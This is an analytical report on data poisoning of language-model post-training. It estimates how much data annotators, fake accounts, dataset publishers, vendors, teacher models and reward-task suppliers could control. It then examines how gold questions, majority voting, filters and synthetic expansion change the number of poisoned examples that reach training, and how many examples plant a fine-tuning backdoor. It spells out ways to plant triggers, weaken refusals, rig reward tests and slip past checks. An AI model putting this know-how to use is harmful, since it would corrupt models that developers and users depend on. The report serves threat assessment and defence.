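An attacker who is already an annotator earns these wages instead of paying them. The time is also an upper estimate, since someone who only wants to favour responses containing a certain word need not read carefully. Wang and colleagues prohibited annotators from using language models, but a malicious annotator would have little reason to obey and could have a model do most of the reading.

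A paid annotator is limited more by the number of tasks the employer assigns. Lambert describes a typical preference-data contract as lasting six weeks. Someone who worked 40 hours a week for the whole contract could label about 2,900 pairs at five minutes each. Labeling 10,000 pairs in that time would take four full-time annotators, if the vendor gave them enough work.

Ratings are quicker. If a user needs 30 seconds to paste a prompt, wait for the answer and click a button, 100 ratings take 50 minutes, 1,000 take about eight hours and 10,000 take 83 hours. At the same speed, the 45,000 prompts in the attack on Chatbot Arena would take 375 hours by hand. A script would be much faster, which is why sites try to block automated use.

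### Colluding annotators and fake accounts

When annotators collude, their shares of the data add up. To control 10 percent, a common rate in experiments, an attacker would have needed four average InstructGPT contractors or three of Anthropic's prolific workers. With HelpSteer3, the attacker would have needed about 640 average annotators, or 64 to control 1 percent. It is easy to imagine three or four colleagues colluding, but a conspiracy of 640 people in dozens of countries would be hard to keep secret unless one organisation managed all of them.

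An attacker could instead get around any per-account limit by using several accounts. InstructGPT took at most 200 prompts from each customer account, so one person with five accounts could have supplied 1,000. If a chat product accepted at most 50 ratings per account for training, the attacker would need 20 accounts for 1,000 ratings and 200 accounts for 10,000. The attacker would still have to make every rating, but the ratings would look like the opinions of many people.

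False identities are probably much harder to maintain in paid annotation. OpenAI gave its contractors a screening test, and each false HelpSteer3 specialist would have needed a convincing degree or employment history. Volunteer projects are more exposed to fake accounts. OpenAssistant automatically removed messages that several users had flagged as spam, so a group of fake accounts could have removed honest answers as well as adding its own. Human moderators watched for this behaviour using a "Trollboard" of the users who had attracted the most complaints.

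### Do bots make contamination more common?

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) argue in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* that real contamination is higher than these individual shares suggest, and that developers should expect much more than a fraction of a percent. They cite estimates that bots make up 5 to 15 percent of Twitter users, and reason that the share of stealthy malicious contributors could be similar or higher. They also mention reports of influence campaigns with up to two million full-time participants. Known cases would be an underestimate, since successful attackers avoid detection.

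The comparison with Twitter has several weaknesses. Bots' share of accounts can differ from their share of the data produced, and from their share of the data a developer selects for training. Bots also have many owners and purposes. If 10 percent of accounts were bots and one bot in a hundred belonged to a particular attacker, that attacker would control 0.1 percent of the accounts. Almost anyone can open a social media account, but a paid annotator has to be hired and usually has to pass a test.

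The argument is stronger for thumbs-up ratings and open volunteer projects, where joining is easy and the organiser knows little about the contributors. Even there, it supports a suspicion but doesn't establish a particular rate. Bouaziz and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic rate is hard to estimate, and tested rates from 1 to 48 percent on image classifiers. Their attacker could see the model's weights and create new poison at every step of training, which is far beyond what an annotator or user can do.

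The Reddit example is more useful than the bot estimates. A few people on a forum devoted to counting made more than 160,000 posts, and one of their usernames became so common that it received its own token in GPT-3's vocabulary. Like Anthropic's 20 prolific crowdworkers, they had done far more than everyone else without intending an attack. An equally prolific malicious person could contribute more than a fraction of a percent of a small dataset without using bots.

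## How much can a data vendor, dataset publisher or data-generating model control?

An organisation can control a far larger share of the training data than an individual annotator or user can. In one open recipe, a single model wrote about 78 percent of the fine-tuning examples, and a different model wrote every answer to the safety prompts. When a company trains on one downloaded dataset, the publisher controls all the training data. Attackers in these positions could reach the poison rates of 1 to 10 percent common in experiments, and are limited mainly by the risk of detection.

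### Public datasets in open recipes

Few commercial developers publish what they train on, so the clearest figures come from open projects. *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) list the sources of the SFT data for two model families from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US non-profit. Olmo 3 has a Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly.

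| Recipe and SFT total | Largest sources | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (939,344) | Persona MATH (synthetic maths problems) | 149,960 | 16.0% |
| | Evol CodeAlpaca (programming) | 107,276 | 11.4% |
| | WildChat (users' conversations with chatbots) | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| | Aya (many languages) | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| | FLAN v2 (older language tasks) | 89,982 | 9.6% |
| OLMo 3 Instruct (2,152,112) | Verifiable Reasoning | 310,572 | 14.4% |
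| | WildChat | 302,406 | 14.1% |
| | Tool Use (synthetic dialogues with software tools) | 227,579 | 10.6% |
| | Python Algorithms | 186,345 | 8.7% |
| | Logic Puzzles | 159,882 | 7.4% |

Ai2 produced several of these sources itself. The largest source from an outside publisher is Evol CodeAlpaca, which makes up 11.4 percent of Tülu 3's set and 5.0 percent of OLMo 3 Instruct's. If the publisher had poisoned a tenth of that dataset, more than 10,000 of Tülu 3's training examples, or 1.1 percent, would have been poisoned.

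An attacker who wants to weaken a model's refusals may care more about the safety data, which is a small part of both mixtures. It comes from the same three datasets in each mixture, and one of them, WildJailbreak, supplies nearly half of it.

| Training set | WildJailbreak examples | Share of whole set | Share of safety subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, SFT | 50,000 | 5.3% | 45.1% |
| OLMo 3 Instruct, SFT | 49,965 | 2.3% | 45.3% |
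| OLMo 3 Instruct, DPO | 12,431 | 4.8% | 46.6% |
| OLMo 3 Think (7B), SFT | 41,100 | 1.8% | 45.8% |

If someone poisoned 1 percent of WildJailbreak, OLMo 3 Instruct's SFT set would contain about 500 poisoned examples, or 0.023 percent of the whole set and 0.45 percent of its safety subset. The second figure is close to the lowest fine-tuning rate that Sanderson and colleagues tried. The comparison is only approximate because their rate is a share of refusals alone, while safety datasets also contain harmless requests that the model should answer.

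Ai2 researchers made all three safety datasets, so an attacker would have needed to be an insider at Ai2 or break into its systems. Other developers who copy the recipe are trusting an outside publisher, which has suppliers of its own. According to *WildGuard* (2024), the training part of WildGuardMix, another of the three datasets, has 86,759 items and combines synthetic prompts, real users' conversations and text written by annotators.

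Developers sometimes keep a dataset's prompts but replace its answers, so a publisher may control only the prompts. For OLMo 3 Think, Ai2 kept the safety prompts from Tülu 3 but had DeepSeek R1 write new answers. For the Instruct version, it replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1. A malicious publisher could still have planted a trigger phrase in the prompts, but Ai2 would have replaced the harmful answers paired with it.

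By contrast, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a more recent and larger recipe from Amazon researchers, used both the prompts and the answers as released. It took 9.01 million SFT examples from 17 public datasets, an average of about 530,000 examples, or 5.9 percent, per dataset. The publisher of an average-sized dataset could have poisoned 1 percent of the total by poisoning about one in six of its own examples.

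The checks in these projects are mostly for accidental problems. For Tülu 3, the researchers reviewed each public dataset by hand and traced where its parts came from, mainly to get varied data with clear licences. Chang and colleagues checked that examples had the right format and removed 4,187 that overlapped with their planned tests. A well-formatted poisoned example that resembled no test question would have passed these automatic checks. A person reading samples might spot crude poisoned examples, but would need luck to find 500 subtle ones among 50,000.

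### When one publisher supplies everything

A small company that adapts a model to its own needs may train it only on a single downloaded dataset. Sun and colleagues had this kind of victim in mind when they put 10 poisoned examples in a set of 1,010, or about 1 percent. The publisher of such a dataset chooses the poison rate and could raise it to 10 or 50 percent, as long as the customer didn't read the data or notice the model behaving oddly.

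Research teams already rely on single publishers. The experiments in *WildTrace* (2026) use 2.15 million SFT examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 reinforcement learning prompts from Ai2's Dolci collections, which were used to train OLMo 3. The fine-tuning set in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) consists of 200,000 conversations from three Nvidia datasets. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) also includes Nvidia collections in its SFT data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) adds to the growing supply of ready-made mixtures by releasing its complete SFT mixture and its preference pairs.

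Ai2 and Nvidia would risk their reputations by publishing poisoned data, and many people look at their datasets. An unknown account that uploads a specialised dataset, such as legal questions in Portuguese, has no reputation to lose and gets little scrutiny. Fewer developers would probably use its dataset, but each of them might train on almost nothing else.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, report an anonymous survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry. They recruited unpaid respondents between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT. Of the respondents, 71.6 percent said that third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6 percent said that the data was public.

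Even when outsiders cannot alter data inside the company, someone could have altered it earlier if it came from a public source. Grosse and colleagues therefore asked what share of the data came from public sources and compared the answers with the amounts altered in published attacks, most of them on image models.

| Share of training data | Respondents who took this share from public sources | Poisoning papers that altered this share | Backdoor papers that altered this share |
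|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Under 10% | 20.4% | 1 | 12 |
| 10 to 30% | Under 10.7% | 13 | 20 |
| Over 30% | Under 30.3% | 3 | 0 |

The two upper limits are estimates, because the questionnaire's answer options did not match these ranges, and 20.7 percent of respondents gave no answer. Grosse and colleagues concluded that either a large fraction of the data came from public sources or none did, so most poisoning papers had studied a range that was rare in practice. The table supports their point that the 10 to 30 percent range is rare. However, "a large fraction or none" is too strong, because a fifth of the respondents got some of their data, but less than 10 percent, from public sources.

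The public share of a company's data is also only an upper limit on what one attacker could alter. If 60 percent of the data comes from twelve publishers of equal size, each controls 5 percent. The respondents worked on many kinds of AI and answered before today's open post-training recipes existed, so their percentages can't be applied directly to language models. The survey still shows that access varies greatly between companies, so an attack that needs 20 percent of the data can be impossible against one company and easy against another.

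### What a data vendor can change

A developer that buys all its human preference data from one vendor gives that vendor access to all the human-labelled data in the training set. In the usual purchase Lambert describes, the two sides agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers data in weekly batches. The first weeks are for calibration, and the developer discards more of the data from this period than from later batches because of poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the developer hopes to see the data improving the model. Maths and programming specialists are in such demand that developers must book them weeks ahead, which makes it hard to change vendors at short notice.

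Under this arrangement, a malicious vendor learns what the customer wants, which batches the customer rejected and why. The vendor could wait until it knew what the customer would accept, then poison later batches. It could also spread the poisoned labels across hundreds of annotator IDs, so that no single worker looked suspicious.

Some of the usual quality checks would not help, because the vendor or its platform runs them. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers of image generators obtain preference data. Crowdsourcing platforms insert questions with known answers and keep a trust score for each worker. These checks can identify careless workers, but whoever administers the platform can read the answers and edit the scores. Duan and colleagues also designed poisoned image pairs that looked normal, so that honest workers would label them as the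 attacker wished. They acknowledge that they assumed an attacker would have access to the workforce and could not verify this.

A vendor's management is the least likely attacker, since discovery could destroy the business. An employee or intruder has less to lose but also less access.

- A malicious vendor can alter every delivery, the records of who did the work and the results of its own quality checks.
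- A rogue employee's access depends on the job. Unlike an annotator, an engineer who prepares the files for delivery might be able to change a whole batch. The employee has to hide the changes from colleagues as well as from the customer.
- An intruder needs permission to write to the vendor's files, not just to read them, and has to make the changes before the customer collects the data. The vendor might discover the attack by comparing the delivered files with its own untouched copies.

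Lambert gives $500,000 as the size of a smaller contract. At an invented price of $10 per comparison, that would buy 50,000 preference pairs, delivered in six batches of about 8,300. An engineer who could alter only one batch would need to corrupt 3 percent of it to place 250 poisoned pairs, which would be 0.5 percent of the whole contract. To reach 5 percent of the contract, a rate at the upper end of many experiments, the engineer would have to corrupt 30 percent of the batch, which would be much easier to notice.

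Recent news shows how much developers depend on a few suppliers, and that those suppliers have security problems. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the data vendor Mercor was seeking to double its valuation and had bought another AI-training company, months after it lost Meta's business because of a breach. Kulikova reported for the Russian business site RB.RU that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, had criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a vendor sells the same examples to several developers, poisoning them once could affect every developer that buys them.

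AI companies can share suppliers of other services too. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that security incidents at the three companies involved the same outside firm. That firm tested models, so the incidents concerned evaluation rather than training data.

None of these reports is evidence of poisoning. A leak shows that someone could read or copy data, but a poisoner has to change it and get the altered version into training. A leak can still help an attacker by revealing a customer's instructions and what its data looks like.

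Poor work isn't proof of poisoning either. Lambert says data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action. A contractor who pastes in chatbot answers to finish faster also harms the data. But such work has no trigger and doesn't push the model towards any particular behaviour. It still shows that bad data can get past a vendor's own checks, which would be useful for a poisoner to know.

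### Models that write the training data

A teacher is a model that writes training data for another model. It can supply a larger share of that data than any dataset publisher, because developers use the same teacher to answer prompts from many datasets.

The SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 Think has 2.27 million examples. *Olmo 3* names QwQ-32B as the teacher for sources that add up to about 1.77 million of them, or 78 percent. DeepSeek R1 generated another 12 percent, including the answers to all 89,642 safety prompts. For the DPO stage, Qwen3 32B generated the preferred answer in each of the 200,000 pairs, and a much smaller Qwen model generated the rejected answer.

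| Teacher | Stage | Share of the stage's answers | Share of the safety answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | SFT | 78% | None |
| DeepSeek R1 | SFT | 12% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | DPO | Every preferred answer | Every preferred answer |

The figures show what an attacker could reach by training a teacher model maliciously or by replacing the copy that a developer downloads. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with these models.

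When a teacher model writes every answer, the poison rate depends on how many of the prompts trigger its bad behaviour. For example, if a teacher criticised a certain company whenever a prompt mentioned it, and 1 percent of the 200,000 DPO prompts did so, it would produce 2,000 poisoned pairs without any further action by the attacker. A teacher with a backdoor would produce far fewer. If its trigger phrase appeared in one prompt in 10,000, only 20 pairs would be poisoned, and if the phrase never appeared, none would be.

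A backdoored teacher is therefore most dangerous when the attacker can also influence the prompts. A single dataset, OpenThoughts3, supplied 41 percent of the prompts in OLMo 3 Think's SFT set. Each of its maths problems appears 16 times with different answers, so one planted question could produce 16 training examples. An attacker might put the trigger in a few of these questions, and the teacher would then generate the harmful answers.

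Using many datasets gives less protection than it appears to if the same teacher model generated their data. At least four of the 17 datasets in Rufus-Air include answers from DeepSeek-R1, and at least three include data from GPT-OSS, an open model family from OpenAI. These datasets have different publishers, but a flaw in a shared teacher could affect every dataset that includes its output.

Developers know that a teacher model can pass its habits to the model it teaches. The OLMo 3 team removed examples that mentioned other AI developers, used too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values in their reasoning. It also tested generated programs and checked whether answers followed precise instructions. But a filter for known habits can't find unknown ones, and a program can pass its tests while containing a security hole. These filters also depend on signs in the text,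 and poison from a teacher may leave no visible sign there.

### Tasks, environments and rewards

Automatic checks remove the annotator from much of reinforcement learning, but they give more power to whoever supplies the tasks. The supplier usually provides the reference answer or the test that determines whether the model gets a reward. For tool-use tasks, the supplier may also build the environment, such as a simulated shop with a database the model can search and change.

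Chang and colleagues give an unusually full account of these suppliers, because they built Rufus-Air without commissioning any new human annotation.

| Training stage | Supplier of tasks | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | EvolveCoder, 50.1%; Nemotron, 31.9%; two others | Tests supplied with each problem |
| General tool use | AgentWorldModel, 100% | Code supplied with each task, partly modified |
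| Terminal and software work | Three public collections | Tests supplied with each task |
| Web search | MiroVerse, 100% | Qwen3-32B compares the answer with a reference |
| Open-ended answers | Public preference datasets | Skywork reward model |

A share of 50 or 100 percent is common here because few public collections exist for each skill. The stages are also small. In one, the team kept about 2,000 of 10,000 tool-use tasks from AgentWorldModel after filtering, so 20 malicious tasks would make up 1 percent. The model attempts a task 64 times each time it comes up, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 or 0. Someone who rigged 20 tasks would control the reward for 1,280 attempts in a single pass.

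A malicious supplier could teach the model to write insecure code by writing a test that accepts only solutions with a particular security flaw. GRPO would then make flawed solutions more likely, provided the model already wrote them occasionally. Hillel and colleagues' attack has the same requirement.

Difficulty filters may not remove a rigged task. For the programming stage, Chang and colleagues dropped problems that GPT-OSS-120B could never solve and those their own model solved in all four trial attempts. A rigged problem that both models sometimes solved would survive, because the filter measures only how often solutions pass the test. Reading the test could reveal the rigging. The team had to modify some of AgentWorldModel's tasks, servers and checking code, which gave someone a reason to look, but nobody is likely to read the tests for all 29,405 programming problems.

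When no simple test can check an answer, another model usually assigns the reward, and its supplier can influence every task in the stage. The Skywork model scored all of Rufus-Air's answers in the final stage. In OLMo 3 Think's reinforcement learning, Qwen3 32B judged the general chat tasks, which were about a fifth of the prompts. Qwen3 32B had also written every preferred answer in the earlier DPO stage. OLMo 3 could therefore learn a bias from Qwen3 32B's answers and then earn higher scores for repeating it.

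## How much submitted poison reaches the training run?

A model may train on much less poison than an attacker submits, or on several times as much. If three annotators label each preference pair and the majority decides, a coordinated group with 10 percent of the labels controls only about 2.8 percent of the pairs. Automatic filters probably give less protection, since most look for broken, repetitive or low-quality text, and poison can be well written. Developers can unknowingly multiply poison by having a model write several variants of each submitted example.

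### A formula for counting

The poison count K in the training data depends on three numbers:

K = S × f × c

The number of poisoned examples in the training set is S × f × c, where S is the number the attacker submits, f is the fraction that survive the developer's checks, and c is the average number of copies or variants of each survivor in the training set. If an attacker submits 1,000 examples, the checks remove 60 percent, and each survivor appears in two versions, the model trains on 1,000 × 0.4 × 2 = 800 poisoned examples. This count doesn't show whether 800 examples would change the model's behaviour.

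Published survival rates cover all of a developer's data, whereas f is the survival rate for poison alone. If g is the fraction of all examples that survive, filtering changes the poison rate from p to p × f/g. A strict filter that kept 46 percent of the data but all of the poison would raise the poison rate from 1 percent to 2.2 percent.

A developer can also abandon a whole delivery of data, in which case all the poison in it is lost. Lambert thinks developers likely spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches their final models.

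### Tests and spot checks

Many projects test annotators before letting them start. Annotators for *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in Nvidia's series, took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of comments about Bangladesh's July Uprising, required a score of at least 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. All 14 annotators passed. Such tests can reject people who are bad at the work, but a competent attacker can pass by answering honestly and then submit poison once the real tasks begin.

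Researchers keep testing annotators during the job with gold questions, which have known answers. In the Bangladesh study, gold questions made up 2 percent of the tasks. The researchers paused and retrained annotators whose agreement fell too low, and reviewed the labels in the affected batches. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) describes a higher rate, with three screening questions for every 15 writing tasks, including one that asked how many times the letter R occurs in "strawberry".

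Suppose an annotator labels 1,000 pairs, including 20 gold questions, and reverses 10 percent of the labels at random. They would get about two gold questions wrong and score about 90 percent. That would hardly look suspicious in a project like InstructGPT, where Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. An annotator who reversed only the pairs containing a trigger would probably get every gold question right. Gold questions therefore limit an attacker who wants to corrupt most of their work, but do little to stop one who wants to plant a backdoor.

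Spot checks leave similar room for poison. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset labelled by 70 full-time crowdworkers, accepted a batch only if at least 90 percent of the labels in the inspected part agreed with the inspectors'. If the honest labels already differed from the inspectors' 5 percent of the time, an attacker could falsify about another 5 percent and the batch would still pass.

Anthropic, which chose its crowdworkers by their writing, had even less protection against false labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 percent of the time on average. Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed the weakest possible preference, but an attacker could avoid this by always claiming a stronger one.

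### Several labels for each pair

In both of these early projects, there was usually no second label to contradict a false one. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that most comparisons were each labelled by a single contractor because of cost. Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged alone. To make poisoning harder, Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rank the responses.

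Collecting several labels for each pair changes how much poison gets through. Suppose a coordinated group supplies a share a of all labels, each pair gets three labels, and the majority decides. Suppose also that each label has the same chance a of coming from the group, independently of the other two, and that honest annotators always choose the right response. The group then decides the result for a pair with probability 3a²(1 − a) + a³, where the first term is the chance that it supplies exactly two of the three labels and the second is the chance that it supplies all three. The table also gives the equivalent figures for one label and for five.

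| Group's share of labels | Pairs won with one label | With three | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.18% | 0.015% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |

In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with three labels each, the group with 10 percent of the labels would submit 3,000 false ones and hold the majority on 280 pairs. The group with 2.5 percent would submit 750 and hold the majority on about 18 pairs, or 0.18 percent. That rate applies to several colluders with a combined share of 2.5 percent, or to one person with several accounts. It doesn't apply to a contractor with one account, even though the average InstructGPT contractor had a 2.5 percent share, because one person would normally label a pair only once and could never form a majority alone.

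The independence assumption is plausible when a project assigns tasks at random to a large workforce. *HelpSteer2* (2024), for example, used about 1,000 annotators, who rarely received the same sets of samples. But if annotators can pick their own tasks, colluders can choose the same pairs. A group with 10 percent of the labels could then cast two of the three votes on each pair it targets and decide the outcome for 15 percent of all pairs, compared with 10 percent if each pair had only one label.

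Honest annotators also disagree, which gives a lone attacker some influence. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 10,000 pairs from a dataset called MultiPref, each labelled by four people, and found that preferences diverged on about 39 percent. An annotator with 2.5 percent of the labels would see 7.5 percent of the pairs if each pair needed three labels. If the other two annotators split on 27 percent of those, as InstructGPT's agreement rate implies, the attacker would cast the deciding vote on about 2 percent of all pairs. But many of these would be close calls, and an attacker who wants the model to prefer dangerous answers to safe ones needs to win pairs on which honest people would seldom split.

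The procedure for HelpSteer3 is stricter than a majority vote. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to score each pair of responses from −3 to 3, with no zero, and kept the three scores that agreed most. They discarded the pair if those scores differed by more than 2, and otherwise rounded their average to a whole number. If the three scores favour different responses, the pair survives only when they are a mixture of −1 and 1. Their average then rounds to zero, which counts as a tie, and the team didn't train reward models on ties. A false preference therefore gets through only if all three scores favour it. When a pair has exactly three annotators, a group that supplies 10 percent of the labels would supply all three scores on 0.1 percent of pairs.

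A malicious annotator could also get clean pairs deleted by giving an extreme score that made the three annotators disagree. This might not attract attention, since HelpSteer2's developers removed about 10 percent of their samples for ordinary disagreement.

None of this protects against a vendor that supplies every label. Scale AI managed the HelpSteer3 annotators for general, scientific and programming tasks, and the company Translated managed those for other languages, so each supplied all the labels for its part of the dataset.

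Developers also combine data with different levels of protection. The data for reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) includes synthetic safety examples, a selection of user preferences from Arena, and HelpSteer3. Other annotators' scores can keep a false label out of HelpSteer3, while an Arena vote is one user's opinion.

### Filters on the collected data

After collecting data, developers remove duplicates, badly formatted examples and low-scoring answers. Recent reports give very different rejection rates. *Cosmos 3* (2026) covers the image, video and text data for a family of Nvidia models, in a stage its developers call pretraining. *Bagpiper* (2026) describes an audio model, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) studies writing and instruction-following. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025)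 filtered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, to train reward models.

| Project | Check | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| *Cosmos 3* | Near-duplicates | 4.23% |
| *Cosmos 3* | Quality scores from an AI judge | 22% or 54%, depending on the threshold |
| *Bagpiper* | Quality scores from an AI judge | 25% with one judge, none with another |
| *Olmo 3* | Successive filters on reasoning data | 0 to 1% at each step, for most data |
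| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* | Overlap with test questions | 0.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | Agreement with reward models and AI judges | 35% |

Deduplication mainly hurts an attacker who reuses the same text. If an attacker submits a hundred nearly identical examples, S is 100, but the model might train on only one of them. The attacker could avoid this by having a language model rewrite each example.

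When data is filtered by quality score, f depends heavily on which model does the scoring. Bagpiper's developers kept examples that scored above 3 on average. This threshold removed a quarter of the data when Qwen3-235B did the scoring, but GPT-OSS-120B's scores were so high that everything passed. Fluent poison, such as Shu and colleagues' helpful answers that mention McDonald's, could score as well as clean data with either model.

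Some filters would hinder particular attacks. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) removed harmful content in producing its final set of 871,000 fine-tuning examples, which could eliminate the compliant answers to dangerous requests that an attacker would use to plant a backdoor. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia searched for phrases such as "our party" to filter out nationalistic answers from teacher models, much as Ai2 did for OLMo 3. This search would also remove poison that used those phrases.

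f is zero for poisoned answers that the developer replaces, as Ai2 did with some of the answers in OLMo 3's data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a recipe that reused an earlier model's maths and science problems but had Kimi K3, a newer teacher, write new solutions to all of them. The developers also dropped reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens, which would have removed a brief poisoned answer.

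Selecting the best of several responses can stop an attack even earlier. For part of Anthropic's data, a model usually wrote 16 candidates and a preference model chose which to show the crowdworkers. If the harmful candidates scored badly, a malicious worker would have had no harmful response to vote for.

Liu and colleagues' filter is the most relevant to label flips. If the current reward model gave a pair's existing label a probability above 0.5, the filter kept the pair without further checks. It sent all other pairs to AI judges. Reversing an obvious preference would therefore send the pair to the judges, but reversing a close one might not. If earlier poison had influenced the reward model, the filter might accept more poison of the same kind.

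A pair that an attacker flipped and the developer discarded could still help the developer, because swapping its responses again would correct it. In an experiment, Liu and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some of the 14 million discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data. The reward model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

### When one submission becomes several

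Synthetic expansion makes c larger than 1. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a safety classifier, a separate model that detects attempts to get past an assistant's safeguards. The developer collects examples of such attempts and has a language model write variants of them. In the experiment, 300 collected examples became 1,000 variants, so c was about 3.33. Two other sets of 300 were expanded in the same way, and the developer added 3,000 harmless questions, making 6,000 training examples in total.

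To aim for a poison rate of 1 percent, or 60 of 6,000 training examples, an attacker needs to submit only 18 poisoned examples, because the system uses each submission an average of 3.33 times. Each is used three or four times, so the 18 would produce between 54 and 72 poisoned training examples if every attempt worked. Some attempts fail, so Huang and colleagues treat 1 percent as an upper bound. If half succeeded, about 30 training examples would be poisoned, a rate of 0.5 percent.

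Expansion increases the number of poisoned examples more than their share, because the clean examples multiply too. The 18 submissions are 2 percent of the 900 collected examples, and the 60 poisoned variants are 2 percent of the 3,000 variants. The poisoned share of the full training set rises only because the developer didn't expand the harmless questions. Without expansion, the 18 poisoned examples would have made up 0.46 percent of a set of 3,900.

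Oversampling a scarce category has the same effect. Suppose a fine-tuning set of a million examples includes 20,000 about safety, of which 100 are poisoned. If the developer includes the safety data five times to give it more weight, the number of poisoned examples rises to 500, and their share of the whole set rises from 0.01 to 0.046 percent. Their share of the safety data stays at 0.5 percent, because the refusals that compete with them are repeated too.

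A false human label might also spread to other pairs. In the early rounds of Liu and colleagues' project, the system looked for human-labelled pairs that the reward model got wrong and retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs for each. AI judges then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. If a malicious annotator had reversed a pair's label, the system would probably mistake the mismatch for a reward model error, and the pair could then serve as an example for up to eight others. Nobody has measured how often the judges would copy the false label.

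Repeated passes through the data are separate from c, but they can greatly increase the model's exposure to poison. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned for 16 epochs, so an average contractor's 320 or so examples produced about 5,100 exposures in total. The number of useful passes can depend on the source of the answers. Nvidia found that one pass was nearly enough for an earlier model whose reasoning data came mainly from DeepSeek V4 Pro, but that Nemotron 3.5 Super kept improving over several passes through Kimi K3's answers.

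## In supervised fine-tuning, does the number or the share of poisoned examples decide success?

When an attacker wants to plant a backdoor, the number of poisoned examples in the fine-tuning set matters more than their share. In one set of experiments, a hundredfold increase in dataset size barely changed the number needed. But that number ranges from a few dozen to about a thousand depending on the behaviour, and researchers have seldom tested it with large amounts of competing data. Damage to a model's general ability probably depends more on the share.

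### A hundred times more data

The best-known evidence comes from pretraining. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents containing a trigger followed by gibberish in the training data. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data contained 250 of these documents, but none did with 100. The larger models were trained on proportionally more clean text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

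The figure of 250 comes from pretraining and is not a threshold for fine-tuning. Even for pretraining it is approximate, since the researchers tried nothing between 100 and 250, and it applies to one simple behaviour. Anthropic warned that more complex behaviours, such as getting past a model's safety training, might not follow the same pattern, and noted that earlier researchers had found them harder to plant.

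In the fine-tuning experiments, Souly's team tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Each poisoned example paired such a request with a harmful answer. The rest of the training set consisted of harmful requests with refusals and harmless instructions with ordinary answers. The training sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples in total, and the model trained on each set once, in batches of 32.

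Success depended almost entirely on the poison count. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^K)

Here n is the total number of examples and K is the poison count. As K grows, 0.86^K shrinks towards zero, and the influence of n shrinks with it. Solving the formula for K gives these counts:

| Total examples | Poison count for 50% ASR | Poison count for 80% ASR | Poison rate at 80% ASR |
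|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 30 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 19 | 32 | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 34 | 0.034% |

These figures are approximate because they come from a fitted curve. The curve levels off at 86 percent, for example, but one model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 complied with 96 percent of triggered requests. That model refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93 percent of those with a similar but incorrect phrase.

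The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's API, although this model needed more poisoned examples before it complied with harmful requests. The reason is unclear because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service. In a second experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo learned to answer English questions in German after the trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80 percent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

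The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. In the German experiment with 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed for 80 percent success from 20 to 90. Llama also needed more poison at lower learning rates. An attacker who only supplies data normally can't see this setting, so they would have to submit extra poisoned examples to be safe.

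### How much of the clean data competed with the poison?

In the experiments on harmful requests, Souly and colleagues always used as many refusals as poisoned examples. A set of 100,000 examples with 50 poisoned ones therefore had 50 refusals and 99,900 harmless instructions. When they enlarged the dataset a hundredfold, they added almost only harmless instructions, which do little to train the model to refuse harmful requests.

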